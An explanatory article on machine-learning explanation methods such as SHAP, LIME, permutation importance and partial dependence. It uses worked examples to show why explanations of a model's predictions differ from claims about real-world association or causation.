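# What a Model's Explanations Can and Cannot Show About the World

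## From a process in the world to an explanation of a model

Explanation methods in machine learning describe how a trained predictive model uses its inputs. Many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have no coefficients that a person could read off. Researchers therefore run an explanation method on the trained model to find out which inputs (called features) its predictions depend on and in which direction. The two methods that dominate applied research are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

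People often want to understand what a model predicts rather than the model itself. A biologist who predicts a disease from gene activity wants to understand the disease, and a telephone company that predicts which customers will leave wants to know why they leave. But an explanation describes the model. Whether the biologist can also learn about the disease from it depends on several steps between the world and the explanation, each of which can go wrong.

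### The steps from process to claim

The chain begins with the data-generating process, the real process that produces the features and the outcome. For heart disease, this includes the biology of the arteries and how doctors decide which patients to send for tests. A dataset is a sample from that process. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk et al., 2024) uses a dataset of 270 patients with 13 features each, such as age, type of chest pain and stress test result, and one outcome, whether the patient has heart disease.

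A learner is the training procedure. It takes a dataset and a random seed (a number that fixes its random choices) and returns a model, a fitted function from feature values to a prediction. Wright and colleagues distinguish the two because people call both a "model". Their learner in this example is the random forest, which grows many decision trees on resampled versions of the data and combines their predictions. With other patients or another seed, the same learner could have returned a different model.

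An explanation method then takes the model and some data and returns a description of how the model uses its features. Finally, a person looks at the description and writes a claim.

The heart disease data show how a problem with the sample can affect the explanation of a model. When Wright and colleagues plotted their model's average predicted risk against age, the curve rose most steeply between 52 and 60, which makes medical sense, but it fell between 30 and 43. They did not take the fall as evidence that heart disease becomes less likely over those years. The data include few patients under 40, so the curve is unreliable there, and the younger patients in the study had more heart disease than young people in general, most likely because of how patients entered the study. The plot described the model correctly, but the model had learned from a sample that misrepresents young people.

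### Four methods on one small table

The four most common methods are easiest to understand with numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose a telephone company has these invented records on four customers and a model that predicts the probability that a customer will leave.

| Customer | Complaints last year | Discount | Left | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | no | 0.1 |
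| B | 1 | yes | no | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | no | yes | 0.9 |

The model starts at 0.1 and adds 0.2 for every complaint, or only 0.1 for every complaint if the customer has a discount.

**Permutation importance** is the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled. If leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, and the error is the squared difference between outcome and prediction, the four errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.105. Suppose the complaints column is reversed, so that A has four complaints and D has none, and everything else stays in place. The model's predictions become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mean error rises by 0.50 to 0.605. The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so analysts usually repeat the shuffle and average the results. Over all 24 possible orders of the complaints column, the average rise is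 about 0.23. The same calculation for the discount gives only 0.0025.

Leo Breiman devised this measure for random forests in 2001, and later authors extended it to any model. Wright and colleagues advise computing it on data not used for training. In their heart disease example, shuffling the number of major blood vessels visible on an X-ray test raised the classification error by around 87%, more than shuffling any other feature did.

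**A partial dependence plot** is a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature is set to different values. To find its height at four complaints, an analyst sets every customer's complaints to four, leaves their discounts unchanged, and averages the predictions. Here the predictions are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so the average is 0.7. The average is 0.1 at zero complaints, 0.25 at one and 0.55 at three, so the curve is a straight line that rises by 0.15 per complaint. No customer in the table has that slope, because the model adds 0.2 per complaint for A and D and 0.1 for B and C. An analyst can see this difference by drawing one line per customer before averaging (an "individual conditional expectation" plot). Wright and colleagues drew such lines for resting blood pressure and found that, as pressure increased from 100, the predicted risk fell for some patients and rose for others.

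**A SHAP value** is a feature's share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The average prediction in the table is 0.4 and the prediction for D is 0.9, so the gap to divide between complaints and discount is 0.5. If we fix complaints at D's four and average the predictions over the four customers' discount values, we get 0.7. If we fix only D's lack of a discount and average over the four customers' complaint counts, we get 0.5. Complaints therefore add 0.3 if they are fixed first (from 0.4 to 0.7) and 0.4 if they are fixed second (from 0.5 to 0.9). Their SHAP value is the mean of the two, 0.35. The missing discount adds 0.1 if it is fixed first and 0.2 if it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is 0.15, and the two SHAP values add up to the gap of 0.5.

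The rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who worked together. For a model with *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The value *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* keep the values of the case at hand and the others take values from the data. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. With two features it is always one half. The heart disease data has 13 features, so the sum covers 4,096 sets for each feature of each patient. That number doubles with every added feature, so software usually approximates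 the sum or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Other definitions of *v* can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

A SHAP value applies to one case. To rank features over a whole dataset, analysts average the absolute SHAP values for each feature. In the table, this gives about 0.24 for complaints and 0.10 for the discount.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model around one case and reports the coefficients. It makes up similar cases, gets the original model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted regression in which closer cases count more. For customer D, suppose the cases are D unchanged (weight 1), D with three complaints (weight ½), D with a discount (weight ½), and D with both changes (weight ¼). The original model's predictions for these are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The best-fitting linear model adds about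 0.17 per complaint and subtracts about 0.37 for a discount. Real implementations generate many similar cases at random. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard version also sorts numeric features into bins and shrinks the coefficients, and that the random seed somewhat affects the result.

One model and four customers have produced several different numbers for the discount. The discount hardly matters by permutation importance, but by average SHAP value it matters almost half as much as complaints. Both results are right. Shuffling the discount makes the predictions for B and D worse on average but improves the one for C, who left in spite of a discount, so the total error barely changes. SHAP values measure how far the discount moves the predictions, whether towards the truth or away from it. The signs also differ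 for D, whose SHAP value for the discount is positive because not having one puts D above the average prediction, while the LIME coefficient is negative because a discount would lower D's prediction.

The calculations behind the partial dependence plot, the SHAP values and the LIME coefficients don't use the column that records who left. Those outcomes affect the results only through the fitting of the model. Permutation importance does use the column, but only to measure this particular model's error.

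### Model-level and world-level claims

A model-level claim is about how features affect the model's predictions, while a world-level claim is about how features relate to the real outcome, whether by association or by cause. Wang and colleagues give an example of each in their instructions for sorting published papers. The model-level example is that a feature "increases the predicted probability", and the world-level example is that it "increases customer churn" (customers leaving).

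For the telephone company, the model-level sentence would be "more complaints raise the predicted probability of leaving". This follows from the model's formula, so no new fact about customers could make it false. Without the word "predicted", the sentence becomes a claim about customers, which could be false even though the model has not changed. The two sentences are so similar that a writer can switch from the first to the second between a paper's results and discussion without noticing.

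A claim about the world can be associative or, more strongly, causal. "Customers who complain more leave more often" is an associative claim, which the company could check against its records without any model if it had enough customers. "Complaining makes customers leave" is a causal claim, and the company could not establish it even with a perfect record of who complained and who left, because bad service could cause both. In a doctoral dissertation on what explainable AI explains, Timo Freiesleben distinguishes associative from causal explanations, and explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon it represents.

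An experiment in Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, shows how much a model can differ from the process that generated its data. They generated 20 features and an outcome independently at random, so no feature was related to the outcome. They then trained an XGBoost model, a sequence of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, on a small sample. The model overfitted, meaning it picked up accidental patterns in the sample. The SHAP values correctly showed that the model relied on a number of features, but a reader who took them as a finding about the data-generating process would have reported relationships that did not exist. Permutation importance, computed on fresh data, was about zero for every feature.

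This experiment is a harsh test of the world-level reading because its model has no predictive power. Molnar and colleagues also give the best reason for drawing conclusions about the world from a model, which is that if the model approximates the data-generating process well enough, its interpretation should reveal something about that process. A model that predicts new cases well must have picked up something real, and it would be odd if a description of the model reflected none of it. But it is hard to tell when the approximation is good enough. In simulations with known relationships, Wang and colleagues found that high accuracy was necessary for explanations to match the truth but did not guarantee it.

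### How common the slide is

Wang and colleagues have also made the most direct count of how often researchers treat an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. They first searched business-related fields in Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for papers published between 2017 and January 2026 that contained "SHAP" or "LIME". They added working papers from the repository SSRN to the more than a thousand results, then screened papers by hand until they had 150 that actually used one of the methods to explain a model. Next, they searched three lists of leading business journals and kept all 56 papers that qualified. The two searches produced 181 different papers, of which 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME, with some using both.

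Human coders sorted the papers into those that clearly extended explanations to the data, those with ambiguous wording, and those that limited them to the model. As a check, the language model GPT-5.2 then read every paper. It labelled a paper as misuse only if the paper had no statement limiting the interpretation to the model, gave no warning against going further, inferred relationships with the real outcome, and drew managerial recommendations from the explanations. Where the human and machine labels disagreed, the researchers went back to the paper and decided.

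By this count, 77 of the 181 papers (42.5%) made world-level claims. The share was 16.1% in leading journals (9 of 56) and 54% in the others (68 of 125). The overall figure therefore depends a good deal on the mix of journals. Papers from leading journals make up almost a third of this sample, and a sample with a smaller share of them would probably have given a higher figure.

The coding counts associative wording as a world-level claim, so the figure groups papers that say a feature "is associated with" higher sales with papers that say the feature drives sales. The coders judged what papers asserted without testing whether it was true, and some of the 77 papers may well be right about their customers. The published protocol also contains a slip. The label of misuse requires a severity score of 4, but the scale in the instructions to GPT-5.2 ends at 3, so nobody could apply the rule as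 printed. This probably matters little for the total, since people settled the disagreements.

Medical reviews have counted a related but broader error, the mixing of prediction with causal inference, mostly in studies that use ordinary regression. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, examined 40 cohort studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis and found some conflation in 32. The 30 studies with a predictive question or predictive statistics are the closest match to the slide. Half of these interpreted their predictors causally, and 19 proposed interventions to change them. An earlier scoping review, *Prediction or causality*, sampled 180 observational studies from top journals in six medical fields and found conflation in 46 (26%). It was less common in general medicine and epidemiology journals.

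These rates are not comparable with the 42.5%, because the reviewers looked for different things. Romo and colleagues, for example, also counted causal studies that chose their control variables by predictive power. Still, the medical reviews make it unlikely that SHAP created the problem. Researchers were also interpreting predictive regressions causally, and an explanation method lets them do the same with models that have no coefficients.

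The method is also spreading in health research. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review from February 2026, found 22 studies that used explanation methods, 21 of them SHAP, with a marked increase in 2025. In a passage meant only to introduce the technique, the review describes these methods as clarifying "the direction of the relationship with the outcome", which is wording about the world rather than the model.

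Part of the reason is surely that people need the answer about the world. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, argue that for many people involved in medical AI, a relevant explanation is a causal one, which explanation methods often cannot provide. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) goes further, counting the difficulty of avoiding a causal reading among the important limitations of explainable AI and recommending that trust in a medical model rest on rigorous validation and on studies of its effect on decisions. Hydrologists are more moderate in *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology*. They warn against mistaking the mechanics of a model for the real world, but they value explanations because they can reveal surprises, such as a neglected variable that strongly influences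 predictions and that researchers should then investigate.

Anyone who wants to treat an explanation as a finding about the world has to answer three questions. The first is what exactly the claim is. The second is whether this kind of explanation could support the claim even if everything went well. The third is how stable the explanation is when someone repeats the analysis with new data, a new training seed or a new run of the method.

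## Five things that "this feature matters" can mean

To check a claim that a feature matters, a reader needs to know what it would mean for the feature not to matter. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes five possibilities: the model ignores the feature, the feature is unrelated to the outcome, it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide, models predict equally well without it, or changing it does not change the outcome. A feature can matter in some of these senses but not others, so two analysts who disagree about whether it matters can both be right.

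### The five definitions

In the formulas below, $X_j$ is the feature in question, $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features, $Y$ is the outcome and $f$ is the model.

A model ignores a feature if its predictions never depend on that feature's value. In that case some function $g$ of the other features gives the same predictions:

$$f(x)=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for all }x$$

A feature is independent of the outcome if knowing the feature alone doesn't change the probabilities of the outcome:

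$$P(Y\mid X_j=x)=P(Y)\quad\text{for all }x$$

This condition is stricter than zero correlation. If the outcome is the square of a normally distributed feature with mean zero, their correlation is zero even though the feature completely determines the outcome.

A feature adds no information if it is independent of the outcome once the other features are known:

$$P(Y\mid X_j,X_{-j})=P(Y\mid X_{-j})$$

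*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease when each is considered on its own. The doctor may also want to know whether a particular biomarker is worth measuring because it adds information when all the others are available.

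Dropping a feature costs no accuracy if the best model without it has the same expected error as the best model with it:

$$\min_{g\in\mathcal F_{-j}}\mathbb E\bigl[L(Y,g(X_{-j}))\bigr]=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr]$$

Here $L$ is the loss (the measure of error), $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, such as all linear models, and $\mathcal F_{-j}$ contains the models in that class that don't use the feature. The answer can change with the class or the loss.

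Finally, a feature has no causal effect if the outcome has the same probabilities whatever value someone gives the feature:

$$P(Y\mid do(X_j=x))=P(Y\mid do(X_j=x'))\quad\text{for all }x,x'$$

The notation *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the feature to a value instead of observing it.

Of the five definitions, only the one for ignoring a feature concerns a single fitted model. The other four describe the data-generating process.

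### Copies and combinations

Three small cases are enough to pull the five meanings apart.

| Does the feature matter? | Exact copy of a useful feature | One of two coins in XOR | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | depends on the model | yes | yes |
| It is associated with the outcome | yes | no | no |
| It adds information to the other features | no | yes | yes |
| Dropping it costs accuracy | no | yes | yes |
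| Setting it changes the outcome's probabilities | no, if it is only a second record | no, if the other coin stays random | no |

Suppose a telephone company stores each customer's number of complaints twice, in its call centre and in its billing system, and the two columns always agree. Both columns are associated with customers leaving, but neither adds anything to the other. The company could delete either column without making its predictions of who will leave less accurate, but not both.

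Whether the model uses the copy depends on chance or on how the learning algorithm works. A model could use only the first column, only the second, or the average of the two. Its predictions for real customers would be the same in each case, so no amount of data from the same process can show which model is right. Permutation importance would still differ between them. If the outcome equals the copied feature exactly and has a variance of 1, shuffling the first column raises the mean squared error by 2 for a model that uses only that column, by 0.5 for a model that averages the two, and by 0 for a model that uses only the second.

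In a variant that Ewald and colleagues describe, the outcome equals the first feature, and the second feature is a copy of the first with noise added. The second is still associated with the outcome and still adds no information once the first is known, but a perfect prediction now requires the first.

The XOR case is the reverse. Two people each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads, which programmers write as $Y=X_1\text{ XOR }X_2$. Knowing one coin doesn't help you predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it, just as you need the positions of both switches to work out whether a staircase light with a switch at each end is on. Without one of the coins, the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

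Anyone who screens features one at a time will therefore discard both coins. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give such interactions as the reason that importance scores computed from each feature alone are not enough. A partial dependence plot fails here too. The average prediction is one half whether the first coin is set to heads or to tails, so the curve is flat even though the model cannot predict the outcome without that coin.

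XOR also shows that whether a feature counts as causal can depend on how the definition is worded. Raskutti and colleagues list features of this type as causally relevant in their simulations, which makes intuitive sense because flipping either switch always changes the light. But these features don't meet their own definition, which compares the overall probabilities of the outcome. If the other switch is up half the time, the light is on half the time whichever way someone sets this one. An experimenter who randomised one switch and recorded only the light would find no effect.

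### Suppressors

A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. In the simplest case there is a signal $S$ and an independent noise $N$, and

$$Y=S,\qquad X_1=S+N,\qquad X_2=N$$

The difference $X_1-X_2$ equals the outcome exactly, so the best model gives $X_1$ a weight of 1 and $X_2$ a weight of −1. The two weights are equally large, although $X_2$ is pure noise.

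Suppose that $S$ and $N$ are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Without $X_2$, the best prediction is half of $X_1$, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding $X_2$ reduces the error to zero. Shuffling $X_2$ raises the best model's error from 0 to 2. The average absolute SHAP value is about 0.80 for $X_2$ and 1.13 for $X_1$. However, $X_2$ alone gives no information about the outcome.

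*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this case to warn against reading a classifier's weights as a guide to where brain activity originates. Neuroscientists train classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, such as imagining a movement of the left or the right hand, and often take a large weight on a recording channel as a sign that the activity originates there. But a channel that records only the heartbeat can also get a large weight, because the classifier needs it to subtract the heartbeat from another channel that records both the heartbeat and the brain signal.

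The channel without any signal can even get the larger weight. In a second example from the same paper, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss what should have been removed.

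The neuroimaging paper's remedy is to convert the weights into "activation patterns". For a model with one output, these are proportional to the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the simple case above, the covariance is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so the conversion removes the noise channel. Brain researchers still use this conversion, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, which justifies it with almost the same two-feature example. Unlike the weights, activation patterns measure linear association one feature at a time, so they would be zero for both XOR coins.

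Martin and Haufe give a medical example of a suppressor. A doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 15%, regardless of breakfast. With a reading of 125, the probability is about 47% if the patient ate 40 units of carbohydrate, but below 0.01% if the patient ate 100, because breakfast alone then accounts for the reading. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative SHAP values, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

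Researchers disagree about whether a method should give a suppressor any importance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, hold that a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is associated with the outcome. Otherwise, they argue, an expert cannot use the explanation to check a model, find new relationships or choose what to change in the world. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, SHAP and LIME all fail this requirement. Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The predictions $X_1-X_2$ are unrelated to $X_2$, because the model includes $X_2$ only to remove its contribution to $X_1$. Similarly, a model might include age to correct blood pressure for its normal rise with age, even if age had nothing to do with the disease.

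The requirement is sound for anyone who, like the surgeon, wants to locate a signal. It is too narrow as a general standard, because it would also forbid giving importance to either XOR coin, and a doctor who stopped asking about breakfast would make worse diagnoses. A suppressor's high score correctly indicates that the feature adds information, and the error is reading it as evidence of association. A reader can't tell from the score alone which kind of feature it belongs to. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that explanation methods do not even distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the outcome and another feature.

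### When the meanings coincide

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of the five meanings agree under certain conditions. These conditions are not necessary for agreement, but each excludes a common situation.

A feature improves accuracy exactly when it adds information about the outcome, provided that the class of models includes the true probabilities of the outcome, both with and without the feature, and that only the true probabilities minimise the loss. Cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, meets the second condition. Squared error fails it because a model can minimise squared error by predicting the right average. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which one feature sets the average of the outcome and another sets only its spread. The best model under squared error ignores the second feature, even though it contains information about the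 outcome.

A class of models that is too simple causes the opposite problem. Suppose the outcome is the square of $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a column containing that square. $X_2$ adds no information to $X_1$. But a linear model cannot square $X_1$, so an analyst who only considers linear models will find that dropping $X_2$ makes the predictions worse.

Raskutti and colleagues rely on three assumptions to conclude that a function uses exactly the features that add information. The function must be the true one that generates the outcome, without noise, it must be sufficiently smooth, and the other features must never fully determine the value of the feature being considered. The third assumption fails if another feature is an exact copy of that one. A fitted model usually violates the first. In an experiment by Molnar and colleagues, for example, an overfitted model used features that had no relation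 to the outcome.

If the features are independent of each other, a feature that is associated with the outcome also adds information. The reverse is also true if the features don't interact, but if they do, a feature can add information without being associated with the outcome on its own, as XOR shows. Ewald and colleagues consider independent features unrealistic in most applications.

If someone assigns a feature's values at random, as in a clinical trial, its association with the outcome matches its causal effect. Without random assignment, a feature with no effect on the outcome can still predict it if the two share a cause. A feature can also affect the outcome but add no information, if it acts only through another measured feature whose value is already known.

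### Which method addresses which meaning

Ewald and colleagues stress that no importance score can show both whether a feature is associated with the outcome and whether it adds information. The methods in common use mostly address something other than association. An analyst who wants to know only about association may not need a model, since a direct statistical test of the feature against the outcome is enough.

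Ordinary permutation importance is the hardest measure to match to one of these meanings. Shuffling a column breaks its relation to both the outcome and the other columns, and either break can raise the error. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the importance is non-zero, the model uses the feature, and the feature is related either to the outcome or, among cases with the same outcome, to the other features.

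Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which a feature is related to another feature but not to the outcome. The two features are identical, and the model's prediction is the difference between them. This difference is always zero, which is the best possible prediction, with an error of 1. After one of the columns is shuffled, the difference is no longer always zero and the error rises to 3. The shuffled feature therefore has a permutation importance of 2, although it has no relation to the outcome.

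Conditional permutation importance avoids this problem. It replaces the feature's value with one that is plausible given the case's other features, which preserves the relations among the features. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors between cases, and add them back to the predictions. If a feature adds no information, data with correctly drawn replacements have the same distribution as the original data, so any model's error stays the same on average. An importance other than zero is therefore evidence that the feature adds information, even if the model is poor. The method's weakness is that the analyst also has to estimate the model that generates the replacements from data.

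Leave-one-feature-out importance (also called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out") compares the model with a second one that the same learner trained without the feature. It measures directly whether dropping the feature costs accuracy, at the price of training another model for every feature. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that under squared error it is closely related to conditional permutation. If $\mu(X)$ is the best possible prediction, then

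$$\text{leave-one-feature-out}=\tfrac12\,\text{conditional permutation}=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X)\mid X_{-j})\bigr]$$

The last expression is the average uncertainty left about the prediction when only this feature is unknown. For the suppressor above, leave-one-feature-out gives 0.5 and conditional permutation gives 1.

Two kinds of global importance build on Shapley values. The average absolute SHAP value describes only how the model uses a feature. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides the model's accuracy among the features by averaging how much each one improves the predictions when added to different subsets of the others. In the suppressor case, $X_1$ alone halves the error, $X_2$ alone does nothing, and together they remove the error, so SAGE gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Two exact copies of a feature get 0.5 each, although leave-one-feature-out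 gives both zero.

The table combines results from Ewald and colleagues and from later papers. "Optimal" means that no model could have a lower expected loss. The SHAP row assumes the calculation from the telephone example, and the SAGE row assumes that absent features take values plausible given the known ones.

| Method | Meaning it addresses | What a non-zero value shows | What a zero value shows |
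|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Use by the model; association only under strong assumptions | The model uses the feature. It is also associated with the outcome if it is unrelated to the other features among cases with the same outcome | No association, if the model is optimal under cross-entropy and the feature is unrelated to the others, both overall and among cases with the same outcome |
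| Conditional permutation | Added information | The feature adds information, if the replacement values are drawn correctly | No added information, if the model is also optimal under cross-entropy |
| Leave-one-feature-out | Cost in accuracy, and through it added information | The feature adds information, if both models are optimal | No added information, if both models are optimal under cross-entropy |
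| Average absolute SHAP value | Use by the model | The model uses the feature | The model ignores the feature, if the value is also zero on data with every column shuffled separately |
| SAGE | Information added to at least one subset of the other features | The feature adds information to some subset, possibly the empty one, if the model is optimal | It adds none to any subset, if the model is optimal under cross-entropy |

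The condition in the SHAP row comes from Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed a function on ring-shaped data where one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every data point, even though the function clearly depends on it. The SHAP calculation also uses predictions for combinations of values off the ring, and these can cancel the feature's effect. If an analyst first shuffles every column separately, so that the data cover such combinations, an average SHAP value of zero means the model ignores the feature. The function was designed to produce this cancellation, so the example isn't evidence that such cancellations are common.

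Researchers have not settled what SAGE measures when it fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. Ewald and colleagues gave no clear guidance on how to interpret the resulting values. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) links this version to the information a feature adds to the others, because a feature that adds none should not influence a good model's output. Every comparison of the model with and without that feature then gives zero. Features that are exact copies of each other are an exception, because an optimal model may use both.

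Most rows of the table require an optimal model, and Ewald and colleagues concede that in practice nobody can be certain their model is optimal. Conditional permutation is the only method here that can establish added information without an optimal model.

### The difference in practice

A simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows that the problem with permutation importance can arise without a contrived model. They generated 10,000 cases with five features. $X_1$ and $X_2$ were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. $X_4$ was a noisy copy of $X_3$, and the outcome depended on $X_4$, $X_5$ and their product. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in new data, but it also included the terms $0.36X_1-0.36X_2$. These almost cancel in real cases, so permutation importance marked both features as relevant. It also missed $X_3$, which is associated with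 the outcome, presumably because the model used $X_4$ instead.

Conditional permutation and leave-one-feature-out singled out $X_5$, which the guide counts as the correct answer to which features add information. Strictly, $X_4$ also adds information, because $X_3$ reproduces it only up to noise. By the simulation's formulas, dropping $X_4$ would reduce accuracy about 1% as much as dropping $X_5$. All five definitions depend on whether a feature's importance is exactly zero, but an analyst with finite data can hardly tell a very small importance from none.

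Methods disagree in similar ways on real data. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods to 461 breast tumours of two types, with 300 molecular features for each tumour. The predictions of their random forest changed sharply with the protein beta-catenin, and the protein scored high on a method that measures the model's response to a feature. But a test for added information detected no contribution from it. One microRNA showed the reverse, with a fairly flat partial dependence plot and a high score for added information. A biologist might reasonably follow up either molecule, but for different reasons.

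This analysis cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the different meanings, because some of the methods explained the random forest, others used a separately trained XGBoost model, and a few used neither. About 80% of the variation between the methods' results was in how widely they spread importance over the 300 features. The next largest pattern accounted for about 14%, and the researchers interpret it as a contrast between how much the model uses a feature and how much information the feature adds.

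## Explanations that follow the model and explanations that follow the data

The SHAP calculation fills in absent features with values from the data, and software can choose these values in two ways. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from height and weight, and the software has to fill in the weight of a man who is two metres tall. Marginal fill-in ignores his height and uses the weights of everyone in the data. Conditional fill-in uses only weights that are plausible for someone of that height. If $S$ is the set of known features, $x_S$ their values and $X_{\bar S}$ the absent features, the two averages are

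$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same. Some papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The two versions agree if the features are independent of each other, but otherwise they can give very different results. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every study using such explanations report which version it uses.

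Many studies leave this choice to the software. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional fill-in but suggested marginal fill-in as an approximation, because the conditional averages are hard to compute (Chen, Covert and colleagues, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022). The most common SHAP packages use the marginal version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Ordinary permutation importance and partial dependence plots are also marginal, since both change one column without regard to the others.

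### Credit for a feature that the model never uses

The difference is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its two features. Let the model be $f(x)=x_1$, and let both features be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The case to explain is $(1,1)$, for which the model predicts 1. The average prediction is 0, so the SHAP values of the two features must add up to 1.

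| Known features | Average prediction, marginal | Average prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2=1$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $X_2$ alone is known. In that case, marginal fill-in draws $X_1$ from all cases, where its average is 0. Conditional fill-in draws $X_1$ only from cases where $X_2$ is 1, where its average is 0.8 because the correlation is 0.8.

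Averaged over the two possible orders of the features, the marginal values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4$$

With conditional fill-in, a feature that does not appear in the model's formula gets 40% of the credit. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a general formula for linear models with two correlated features. For this model, the unused feature's conditional value is half the correlation times that feature's value. The unused feature can get credit even when the prediction equals the average. In the case $(0,1)$, for example, the conditional values are −0.4 for the used feature and 0.4 for the unused one.

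Both sets of numbers are correct. The marginal value of $X_2$ is zero because changing $X_2$ alone never changes the prediction. The conditional value is 0.4 because a person who knows only that $X_2$ is 1 should expect a prediction of 0.8 rather than 0.

If the correlation were 1, the two features would be exact copies, like the telephone company's two complaints columns. The conditional values for $(1,1)$ would be 0.5 and 0.5 whichever copy the model used, while the marginal values would be 1 for the copy it used and 0 for the other. So models that make the same predictions on real data have the same conditional values but can have different marginal values.

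### What each choice did better

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. It compares the two versions on linear models in three settings.

In the first, they predicted whether people would die within five years, using survey data on 25,535 Americans. Their model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, whose marginal value was therefore zero. When they included body mass index in the conditional calculation, it received credit because it correlated with the other features, and their credit fell. Conditional values thus depend on which columns an analyst includes in the explanation, even columns that the model doesn't use.

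Chen and colleagues next tested a model of loan default, trained on data from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then replaced as many as ten features with their average values, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the features chosen using the conditional ranking sometimes had little or no effect on the model's output.

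This test favours marginal values almost by definition. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the prediction changes when someone sets the feature to the average. The test is still sensible for a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's score, but it can't show whether an applicant who made those changes would be more likely to repay the loan.

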